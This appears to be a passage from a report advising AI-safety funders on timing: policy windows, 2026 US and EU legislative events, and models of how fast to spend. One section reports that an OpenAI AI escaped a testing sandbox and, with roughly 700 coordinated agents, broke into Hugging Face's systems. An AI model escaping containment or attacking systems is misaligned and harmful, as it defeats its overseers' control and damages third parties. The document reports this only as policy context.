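Winter and Bullock propose letting a regulator update such definitions and writing some rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs. They admit that this gives officials a good deal of power over an important technology, and want legislators and the White House to supervise those officials.

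### Which arguments come with a sign to watch

A funder can check a claim about a closing window more easily if something measurable changes as it closes. Several of these arguments have a clear mechanism, and a funder can usually work out from it what to measure, even when the researchers don't say.

| Argument | What closes the window | A possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett, chips | Untracked chips suffice for a large training run | Estimates of smuggled and undeclared chips |
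| Barnett, algorithms | Small clusters can train dangerous models | Compute needed to match a fixed level of capability |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small developers catch up | Months until cheap models match a frontier result |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, precedents | Negotiators settle lasting terms | A scheduled negotiation |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, bargains | One country expects to win | Hard to measure |
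| Winter and Bullock | AI arrives before governments can build capacity | Time that comparable agencies took to become effective |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Early designs become fixed | None specific to AI |

Some of these signs are more useful than others. A scheduled negotiation gives a funder a date, although the talks may be postponed. Estimates of how many chips are smuggled are bound to be rough because smugglers hide their shipments. Algorithmic progress can in principle be measured by how much compute is needed to reach a given level of capability, but this doesn't show which level is dangerous.

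### Acting early when nobody can see the threshold

Barnett concedes that none of his pathways has a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how much chip proliferation would be too much, or how to tell whether an AI system could build dangerous successors on its own. Governments may not recognize a threshold until they have crossed it, so he recommends acting early instead of waiting for clearer signals.

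Taken alone, this reasoning would justify urgency at any date, whether 2016 or 2036. If nobody can see the threshold, the world may also have passed it already, in which case money spent on staying below it would be wasted.

The argument improves when it includes a rate of change. Suppose a funder believes that restraint would fail once the number of untracked chips reaches some threshold between 10,000 and 10 million, and that the threshold is equally likely to fall within any of the roughly ten doublings in that range. If there are 10,000 untracked chips now and the number doubles every year, a year's delay brings about a 10% chance of losing the option of restraint. If the number grows by 10% a year, the chance is about 1.4%. If there are only 1,000 untracked chips now, there is no immediate danger at either rate.

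So Barnett's conclusion can follow even though the threshold is unknown, but it depends on how many untracked chips there are and how fast that number is growing. He reports that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, though most are still in American data centres. This growth is relevant, but chips in smaller countries aren't necessarily untracked. An applicant who relies on this argument should provide an estimate of the untracked stock or ask for money to produce one.

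Early action must also address the pathway in question. Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring technology, follow AI capabilities and talk to one another. These measures would not stop algorithmic progress or prevent a company from training a dangerous model, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse. They would let governments intervene, but only before training becomes too cheap to control.

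### What it costs to keep options open

Barnett responds to the worry about premature rules by arguing that preserving options has little downside. Winter and Bullock make a similar argument, but they have rather different measures in mind.

Winter and Bullock have an easier case to make. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. They also want protection for whistleblowers, better information sharing and more government testing of models. Taxpayers, rather than companies, would bear almost all of the cost. Winter and Bullock see almost no limit to the money or political effort that these measures deserve. They think even a measure with a 95% chance of failure would be worth paying for, because so much depends on the outcome.

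That argument can't help a funder choose between projects, because nearly any project can claim a 5% chance of doing some good. Legislators' time is limited as well as money, and every agency would be recruiting from the same small pool of experts.

Barnett says his policies would impose "relatively small costs today", but he gives no estimate. Tamper-resistant trackers in every new AI chip and limits on sales to small buyers would affect many more firms than a reporting rule does. These are costs to innovation, the kind Winter and Bullock take most seriously.

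Preserving one option for governments can also remove another. Barnett wants chip production to stay concentrated so that governments can monitor it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain distributed across democratic countries, because they fear that whoever controls AI could seize power. A government can't fully do both. Describing both kinds of chip policy project as "preserving options" obscures the fact that a funder choosing between them has to decide which danger worries it more.

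There is more agreement about information. Barnett supports mandatory reporting by AI developers, whistleblower protection and independent audits. Winter and Bullock do too, although they think an international ban on frontier development would be bad policy and has no realistic chance in the near future. A funder undecided about restraint could reasonably start with these measures, because inspectors and auditors take time to train and a government could use them whether or not it later restricted AI.

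## Legislative dates and openings after a crisis

Even a well-designed measure needs a moment when lawmakers will take it up, which may come on a scheduled date or after a shock.

### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of these openings in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three largely independent processes, or "streams", that run at the same time. People notice problems, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. Specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years, whether or not anyone wants them. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. A *policy window* is a short period in which advocates can join the three streams by presenting their proposal as the answer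 to a problem that politicians now want to solve.

Windows close for several reasons. Lawmakers may pass something and feel they have dealt with the problem, or they may fail to pass anything and lose interest. The event may drop out of the news, or the officials who cared about it may leave. Sometimes nobody has a workable proposal to offer. Funders can do most about the lack of a proposal, but only in advance, because drafting one and winning over specialists usually takes longer than the window stays open.

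Kingdon's account covers both sudden openings and windows that open on a schedule, for example when a programme comes up for renewal.

### How long attention lasts after a shock

Attention on social media can fade within a day. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that a popular Twitter hashtag stayed among the 50 most used for about 12 hours in 2016, down from 17.5 hours in 2013.

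Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020) that a mass shooting in an American state raised the number of gun bills introduced there by 15% over the following year. Republican-controlled legislatures enacted more laws that loosened gun restrictions after a shooting, while shootings had no significant effect on the laws that Democratic-controlled legislatures enacted. A crisis can evidently lead to more bills without producing the law that most people alarmed by it wanted.

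The economist Anthony Downs explained in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) why public interest fades. People are alarmed at first, then learn what a remedy would cost and who would have to give something up, and by then another issue is competing for their attention. But he thought institutions created while interest was high usually survive. If he was right, it is better to ask for a new agency or reporting system during a crisis than for a promise that depends on continued public pressure.

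### Kasten's plan for a "February 2020" moment

Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, wrote a memo for an event in early 2026 about preparing for such a crisis, and published it in July. He urged people in his field to get ready for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in politics, as the coronavirus was about to do that month.

Kasten thinks many of his colleagues expect a crisis to clear the way for good policies, but have no plan beyond flying to Washington and talking to everyone they know. Officials have no time to think in a crisis, so they use what they already have. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government turned earlier reports on intelligence reform into law. In 2008 the head of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke, could draw on years of research into the Great Depression. Kasten also warns that officials in a hurry will use a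 bad idea if that is what they have ready, as when the government relied on past history in choosing Iraq as an enemy after 2001.

Kasten recommends that every AI organisation write a detailed plan for the one to three crises it considers most likely, update it twice a year, and be able to start on it immediately. The organisation should then work backwards from the plan to identify what it would wish it had already done, such as getting to know the staff of the relevant congressional committees. He expects most organisations to guess the wrong crisis but thinks an imperfect plan is better than none. Some people told him that planning based on the memo had helped them respond to the attack on Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether they changed any policy.

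An organisation that wrongly declares that the great crisis has come "poisons the well" for the rest of the field. But Kasten expects social pressure to make most people start too late, so he advises them not to worry much about acting too soon. His advice seems right for a single group, but a funder that supports ten groups has more reason to worry, and could ask them to agree beforehand on what would count as the signal to act.

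People commenting on the memo disagreed about whether a political opening had already arrived. One compared sudden political attention to a fire hose that nobody has time to aim once the water is on. Another asked whether that was happening now, and a third pointed out that OpenAI had stopped training. A sceptic replied that a real opening would look like the 1929 crash, Pearl Harbor or Sputnik, with governments mobilising on the scale of the Cold War.

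Events in Congress so far support the sceptic's view. But the sceptic's first example is less clear than it looks. As the commenter noted, the New Deal came three and a half years after the crash. It also required the election of a president who wanted it. A shock can matter a good deal and still produce no major law until the politics changes.

### From the attack to the White House accord

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that someone it couldn't yet identify had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible, as Lau, Frame and colleagues recount in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The AI had escaped from a *sandbox*, a sealed testing environment, during an evaluation for which OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, later found that roughly 700 agents had coordinated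 the attack, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Lawmakers reacted within days. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which covers pre-release testing and voluntary incident reporting. Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. In August, more than 50 public interest organisations asked Congress to investigate, and 20 House Democrats asked the Speaker to schedule open hearings immediately.

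State attorneys general could act without a new law. Fifteen of them demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and halt similar tests. Alabama's attorney general then subpoenaed the company under the state's existing deceptive trade practices law, with answers due by 14 September.

In September a different event revived the issue in the Senate, where Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people familiar with the talks said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. Few plans of the kind Kasten recommends would have included a resignation among the likely crises. A plan for a cyberattack would still have been useful, because the senators to call and the bills to offer them were much the same.

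By then the election was too close for Congress to act first. On 16 September, Everett and Gold called the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut" in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026). The House left mid-month, cancelling nearly two weeks of votes so members could campaign, and neither chamber was due to meet in October (Associated Press, *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate*, 2026). On 29 September, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the election.

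That first opening in Congress lasted eight weeks, from OpenAI's announcement to 16 September, and Congress is normally away for most of August. In 2025, Open Philanthropy allowed two months for a grant decision, which would have taken up the whole opening.

Two senators tried to pass bills by *unanimous consent*, a procedure that skips a vote but lets any one senator stop the bill. John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted to require a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that such an open-ended rule could cover search engines and software that checks prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*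 (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection stopped Warner's own safety bill two weeks later.

Paul might have objected to any version of the bill. But he objected partly because it didn't define narrowly enough which systems it covered, and a funder could have paid for careful work on that definition a year earlier.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord instead. It commits the companies to internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

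### What has happened since October

The executive branch did more in October. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents, including limits on agents' network access. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps.

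Those practices came three months after Hugging Face's disclosure and were the closest match to what had gone wrong in July. The bills matched it less closely. As Apollo Research noted, the attack happened too early for a test of the finished model to catch it, and a kill switch helps only after someone has noticed a problem.

In October Anthropic sent a few congressional offices a draft bill. It would let a federal court block a model only if the model created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from specified causes. It would also override some state laws, including California's main AI safety law. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the leading bipartisan bill, and an Anthropic executive said the company would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. Anyone can propose a bill when there is a legislative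 opening, so some groups need money to read and respond to other people's proposals as well as to write their own.

In November more than two dozen House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When AI systems malfunction, the caucus is meant to quickly work out the cause and advise Congress on a response, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). This gives outside experts a natural place to take a prepared plan. But on 4 December Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could make it into a final law.

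### Who had proposals ready, and what passed

The table shows how far each measure had got before the attack and where it stood in early December.

| Measure | First public step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois safety law, with audits | Signed 6 July 2026 | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| California laws on AI evaluators and auditors | Bills introduced in 2025 | Signed in September |
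| Federal review of models before release | Executive order, 2 June | Finalised; voluntary and unpublished |
| FRONTIER Act | House draft, early June | Introduced in July; sponsor rewriting it |
| Secure AI Development Act | Introduced 21 July | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | Not passed |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September | Voluntary |
| Federal incident practices | Published 16 October | Voluntary |

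The only binding measures here are state laws that were well advanced before the attack became public. Illinois' governor signed his state's law ten days before Hugging Face's disclosure, so the attack did not contribute to it. The attack may have helped in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets up certification for independent AI evaluators and another that registers auditors. But both bills had been before the legislature since 2025, and he might have signed them anyway.

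Having a proposal ready was not enough. The FRONTIER Act, which would set up federal oversight of frontier AI, came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June they had put forward a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A month after the attack, the law firm Mintz described a bipartisan federal framework as still stalled over whether to override state laws (*AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition*, 2026). The attack made the problem more visible but gave nobody a new reason to agree about state powers.

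A grant can pay for a better draft, and perhaps for working out a compromise before the crisis, but a dispute between the parties can still outlast the public's attention.

A scandal over AI chips is a more promising case. On 29 October the New York Times reported that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had close ties to a woman whom American officials considered a Chinese intelligence asset. Within about a month, lawmakers were circulating revised text from four existing bills that they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. One of these, the Chip Security Act, would require ways of checking where exported chips are, similar to Barnett's location tracking. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions.

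Here there was a problem to address, proposals had already been written, and Congress was willing to act. The proposals could be added to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. At the start of December, it was still uncertain whether the final text would include the restrictions.

### The midterms changed who governs

The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January 2027 they will control hearings, subpoenas and the agenda, but they will still need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, leaving the Democrats 11 votes short in the Senate and up to 31 short in the House. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects oversight to come first and warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election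 cycle.

The election is weak evidence of a mandate for AI safety, though applicants will surely cite it as one. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined two issues, and many voters worry about what data centres do to their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, likewise attributes the effect on key races to opposition to data centres. A safety group would do better to cite a September poll by AP and NORC, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

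The election was also a deadline for political donors. Public First, a pro-regulation group funded partly by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its industry-backed rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future's win rate was higher mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, so neither group's win rate measures how much its money achieved.

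The deadline for helping Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, came much earlier, at the Democratic primary in June. He lost after Public First had spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him. A donor who decided to support him because of the July attack would have been a month too late. American charitable foundations can't fund campaigns at all, so the date they can use is January, when new committee chairs need staff and briefings.

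Legislators can also block a bill because an election is near. In September a modest bill on data centres and energy costs, which had passed the House 417–3, failed in the Senate on a 57–43 vote, three short of the 60 it needed. Democrats thought it too weak, and they also knew that passing it could help its Republican sponsor keep his seat. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a different, bipartisan bill on data centres. The comparison is rough, but a proposal that fails in October of an election year may do better in November without much change.

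### Dates written into law can move

The European Union's AI Act was due to impose its main duties on *high-risk* systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July, six days before that date, moved those duties to 2 December 2027. A grant proposal timed to the original date was therefore 16 months early. Systems built into products such as medical devices now have until August 2028.

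Attentive applicants had some warning, because the European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were also late. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the EU published the reference for the first official standard, on quality management, on 14 October 2026, more than two months after the original deadline. A funder should therefore ask when a law takes effect, what has to be finished first, and whether that work is on schedule.

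The delay hurt some projects and helped others. A helpdesk for companies that had to comply in August 2026 lost its customers for 16 months, while a team helping to write the missing standards had that much longer to influence them.

A law's content can change as well as its date. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, but on 14 May 2026 its governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Anyone preparing to help companies meet those requirements had to find another use for their funding.

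New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers had to start registering in November. Illinois' audits start in 2028. Congress could still override both. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including outside audits. Trahan's November rewrite would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so a project on Illinois' audits is a safer investment than it was in the summer.

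### What shocks and dates ask of a funder

Staying ready for a shock costs money even in years when none comes. Suppose a funder pays $150,000 a year to keep a small team's plan and draft bill up to date, and each year there is a 20% chance of an opening to use them. The funder then pays an average of $750,000 per opening. That could be cheap for a good chance of improving a national law, or expensive if the bill would have stalled for the reasons that stopped the FRONTIER Act.

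Funders of this kind of work should judge an applicant's readiness by whether it has a finished draft bill, legislators who have agreed to sponsor it, and a plan for who would do what in the first week of a crisis. They shouldn't require applicants to predict the date of the crisis, which is weaker evidence. They should also ask what the team will do in a year when nothing happens. Briefing the new House caucus or testing the draft on sceptical lawyers would be useful even without a crisis.

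Illinois' audits show how far ahead of a legislative date an organisation may need to apply for funding. Suppose an organisation wants to supply the auditors, and the first audits fall in January 2028. If the grant decision takes two months, recruitment three and training nine, the application has to arrive by November 2026. The governor signed the law 18 months before the audits, so the organisation would have only four months to apply.

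Funders can use the same method to decide when to turn a project down. Clayton's assessment is due around the start of February 2027. No new research project could go from application to results in time, but an organisation that already has the findings could write them up over Christmas without a grant.

When a date may move, a funder can split the grant. It might pay for designing the European helpdesk straight away and hold back the running costs until the start date is firm. If those costs were $50,000 a month, waiting would have saved $800,000 over the 16 months of delay.

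## Models of when to spend

Holding back part of a grant until a date is firm is a small version of deciding how much of a whole budget to spend this year and how much to invest. Invested money usually grows, so a funder who waits can pay for more work in total. But if advanced AI arrives first, the extra money comes too late to help. Several people have tried to use this trade-off to calculate a *spending rate*, the share of a fund to give away each year.

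### Patient philanthropy

In *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) set out the economist Philip Trammell's case for *patient philanthropy*, which means investing money now to give more later. Trammell favors waiting for much the same reasons as Hanson does on AI risk, namely that money grows and people learn. The investments might fail or society's values might change, but Trammell thinks the benefits of waiting outweigh these risks.

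Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives the best spending rate for someone who acts alone:

rate = (*rγ* − *r* + *δ*) / *γ*

Here *r* is the yearly return on investments, *δ* is how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay, and *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. If *γ* is 1, the return on investments cancels out and the best spending rate is *δ*.

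In Trammell's paper, *δ* stands for impatience. A constant yearly chance that AI arrives and makes further spending useless has the same effect on the calculation, so the formula also gives a first answer for AI safety. The table assumes that investments return 7% a year.

| How returns diminish | *δ* = 2% | *δ* = 10% | *δ* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 0.5: four times the money does twice the good | Keep waiting | 13% | 33% |
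| *γ* = 1: each doubling adds the same amount | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| *γ* = 2: each doubling halves what is left to gain | 4.5% | 8.5% | 13.5% |

The top left-hand case has no best plan, because among spending rates above zero a lower one always beats a higher one, but spending nothing is the worst plan. In the other cases, a funder who sees a 10% chance of AI arriving each year should spend roughly 10% a year under any of the three assumptions, while at 20% the best rate depends heavily on how fast returns diminish.

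The advice changes when a cause has several funders. Trammell (2020) points out in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that a patient funder has to consider how its spending affects everyone else's. His later paper models two funders who want the same thing but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, and the patient one spends nothing until then. Even a slight difference in their discount rates produces this split. The impatient funder also gains by going first, because it can spend quickly and rely on the other to take over.

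Suppose *γ* is 1, the impatient funder discounts at 10%, and the patient funder discounts at 2%. By Trammell's formula, the patient funder waits about 12 years if they start with equal budgets, and about 31 years if it starts with a tenth of the money.

In AI safety, such differences probably come more from forecasts than from patience. The equations imply that a donor who expects AI in the 2040s should let donors who expect it in 2028 pay for everything now, and start giving when those donors run out of money. This assumes that nobody changes their forecast, which is unrealistic because forecasts have changed often. The game also has other equilibria that leave both funders better off, so they could agree on something less extreme if they talked to each other.

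None of this shows how much a dollar achieves in one year compared with another. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* states that there is "no simple model or empirical finding" for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time, so the people who build models for AI have to guess.

### Dickens's model, which never spends more than 5% a year

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective giving, built a model to test the intuition that short timelines call for faster spending. In it, donors start with a fixed sum and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If AGI arrives before they have paid for enough research, everyone dies. Otherwise, they benefit from whatever money is left.

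The donors spend faster when they expect AGI sooner, but never more than 5% a year. If the median arrival date is around 2050, spending peaks at about 3% a year, and they spend nothing in decades when AGI is very unlikely. If the median is a century away, they spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, they spend 5% a year in the first decade and, if AGI still hasn't arrived, 1–2% a year after that.

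The rates are low in large part because the model assigns value to leftover money. A commenter objected that if AGI turns out well, humanity will have an enormous future and a foundation's remaining balance will hardly matter, so donors should only maximise the chance of a good outcome. An earlier draft of the model maximised only that chance, and under it a foundation would spend a much larger share of its money each decade and, in some conditions, everything it had left.

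Dickens replied that he had changed the model because donors with nothing else to spend money on will obviously spend a lot on safety. He wanted to see whether the link between timelines and spending still held when money had another use, and it did. The commenter suggested giving other causes a separate budget. That seems right for a fund that exists only to reduce AI risk. If so, Dickens's published rates are too low for such a fund.

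### Cook and Corlouer's model, which spends up to 35% a year

Cook and Corlouer (2022) concluded in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* that funders collectively should spend at least 5% of their money each year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They put the actual rate at 3% at most.

Their model has a single funder who controls all the money and cares only about the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can buy *research*, which includes knowledge and trained people, or *influence* over those who develop AI. With their main guesses filled in, three equations describe how the funder's money *M*, research *R* and influence *I* change over time:

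d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *a* − *b*

d*R*/d*t* = *a*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *b*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

In the first equation, money grows at rate *r* and falls with spending on research (*a*) and influence (*b*). In the second, the power of 0.3 means that doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much research, and 3% of the existing stock becomes obsolete each year. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in 2.8 years. Having some influence makes it easier to gain more, but the factor *c* makes it more expensive as competitors arrive. Cook and Corlouer guessed that by 2022 a dollar bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much.

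The model then combines research and influence into a single measure of *preparedness*, *S*:

*S* = (0.6*R*^0.3 + 0.4*I*^0.3)^(1/0.3)

This form lets plenty of research make up for some lack of influence, but not for all of it. The chance of success, *Q*, rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve:

*Q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

A bit more work helps little when the world is very unprepared, a lot when it is half-prepared, and little again when it is well prepared. The constants *l* and *S*₀ set how steep the curve is and where its middle lies. The model multiplies *Q* in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, discounts by 2% a year for other catastrophes that could make the work pointless, and adds up the results. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

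The table shows the model's average recommended spending rate for 2022–2030. The figures in brackets are the improvement over spending 4% a year forever, which is slightly above the actual rate.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
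| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5–6.5% (+2%) |

The improvements are proportional, so if a 4% rate gave a 20% chance of success, a 15% improvement would raise it to 23%. Cook and Corlouer write in their summary that the best plan is usually 15–50% better than spending at the field's pace, but in six of these nine cases the gain is below 15%. The best plan was generally 5–15% better than the simple rule of spending only what the fund earns.

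A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far off, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with decades to spare can save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but saving achieves little if there are only eight years.

Two other results are relevant to Wei Dai's argument that some work has to be done in sequence. In the model, spending was faster when research became harder to speed up as it accumulated, which fits his view. But spending was also faster when research became easier to divide among many people. Cook and Corlouer found the first result more surprising and left it for later work.

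Cook guessed the inputs himself after thinking about each for at least five minutes and "sometimes no more". A commenter suggested replacing these single guesses with ranges, and Cook did so a month later. He drew random values for nearly all the inputs and looked for the spending plan that did best on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. When he allowed the rate to change once, the best plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He warned that he had used few samples, but these results seem a better guide than the individual cases for a funder who doesn't know which case is true. They are also much closer to Dickens's result.

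### Why the two models disagree

If AGI is about a decade away, donors in Dickens's model spend 5% a year, compared with 25–35% for the funder in Cook and Corlouer's model. Part of the gap arises because Dickens's model gives leftover money some value, while Cook and Corlouer's gives it none. Cook later guessed that money probably won't be useful after AGI, which is a reason to give faster.

The models also use different growth rates. Dickens assumes that money earns a market return, whereas Cook and Corlouer assumed growth of 20% a year at first, because new donors had been joining, and 8.5% later. A fund that grows by 20% can give away 20% without shrinking. When Cook and Corlouer assumed slower growth, the recommended spending rate fell, though it stayed above what funders were then spending.

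The models also differ in whether they include influence. Dickens's model includes only research, which a donor can buy at any time and on any scale. If influence becomes more expensive every year, donors have a reason to buy it early. In some versions of Cook and Corlouer's model, this was enough to justify fast spending even with a median of 2050.

### Objections to the second model

Trammell thought the model's general approach was right for someone who could direct the whole field's budget. But a funder who controls only part of the money is playing a game against the others, as in his own papers, and such games soon become too complicated to solve. Cook accepted the point but thought that treating the field as one big funder was a reasonable approximation, because people working on AI risk share a goal. The approximation was perhaps more reasonable when Open Philanthropy supplied about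 two-thirds of the money, as the model assumed.

Trammell also found mistakes that he thought were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One concerns the *fire alarm*, an optional part of the model in which funders learn shortly beforehand exactly when AGI will arrive and rush to spend what they can. Cook wanted late research spending to have poor returns, so he lowered its exponent from 0.3 to 0.05, but the effect of this change depends on the units. If a budget of $500 million is counted in millions, the change lowers the result from 6.5 (500^0.3) to 1.4 (500^0.05), as intended. If the same budget is counted in billions, the change raises the result from 0.81 (0.5^0.3) to 0.97 (0.5^0.05), which makes late spending more effective.

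Cook replied that his main results assume no fire alarm and that he had counted in millions, which avoids the reversal. His later version with ranges does include an alarm, but it uses the same returns before and after the alarm, so it seems to avoid this error. The error does affect the finding that an alarm would improve the outcome by 36–56%. Cook has since called this part of the model "subtly problematic" and said that he had not recomputed the results.

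Another commenter thought that lowering standards enough to spend so much would obviously be a terrible idea, so something in the model had to be wrong. Later in the exchange, the commenter suggested that lavish spending might damage the field's reputation, or that funders might already be supporting every worthwhile project. The model excludes both possibilities because in it an extra dollar always does some good.

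Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest omission from their model was research funded by other people. If there is a lot of this research, the funder's own timing hardly matters.

### The inputs that are out of date

The model started with $4 billion for AI safety, a share of the $32.3 billion that Cook estimated for the whole effective altruism community (people who try to use evidence to do the most good). More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. His fortune had also inflated the 20% growth rate, though large new donations may now raise that rate again.

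The forecasts have also changed. Cook and Corlouer took a median of 2040 from Metaculus as their middle case and treated 2030 as short. Kokotajlo has since given 2030 as his median, and his group's November forecast was 2027. A median of 2030 was eight years away in 2022. A funder who holds it now has less than four years, and none of the nine cases covers a median that close.

The 2022 paper's claim that the field spends at most 3% a year is almost certainly wrong today. It relied mainly on Open Philanthropy's $80 million of AI risk grants in 2021. If the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 were only 3% of the money set aside for AI safety, the total would be about $33 billion, more than Cook's estimate for every cause combined. The paper is therefore not evidence that funders are spending too slowly now. Judging that would require running the model again with new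 inputs.

The model also treats AI progress and safety research as independent. Cook and Corlouer knew that AI might speed up safety research but didn't expect the effect to matter much. METR's findings at Anthropic make it harder to believe that the effect is unimportant.

### A small model to try by hand

A much simpler model shows why the recommended rates vary so much. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate.

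A fund of 1 spends *x* now and invests the rest, which grows by 40% over five years (about 7% a year). With probability *p*, AI arrives within the five years and only the first payment counts. Otherwise the fund spends the rest at the end, and both payments count. Returns follow a square root, so four times the money does twice the good. The fund chooses *x* to maximise

*p*√*x* + (1 − *p*)√(*x* + 1.4(1 − *x*))

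Now suppose other donors will certainly add 2 units at the end of the five years. This adds 2 under the second square root. The table gives the best share to spend now in each version.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Fund acts alone | Others add 2 later |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 47% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% |

If *p* rises from 10% to 30%, the fund goes from saving nearly everything to saving nothing. Reasonable people's forecasts differ by more than that. Under Ord's forecast of a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, the fund would spend about half its money, while under Kokotajlo's forecast of a 50% chance within about four years, it would spend everything. An applicant or funder can therefore get almost any answer from a model like this by choosing a forecast within the range that experts defend.

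Money from other funders has a similar effect. If the later years will be well funded anyway, an extra dollar does less good then, so the fund should concentrate its spending on the period that only it can cover. Trammell's impatient funder can spend quickly for the same reason.

Choosing the wrong spending rate does less harm than the swings suggest, however. A fund acting alone that always spends half now gets within 2.5% of the best result at all three values of *p*. One that spends everything when *p* is 10%, or only a tenth when *p* is 30%, loses 7–9%. A funder who can't settle on a forecast therefore loses little by choosing a middling rate, at least in a model this simple.

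### Growth and learning

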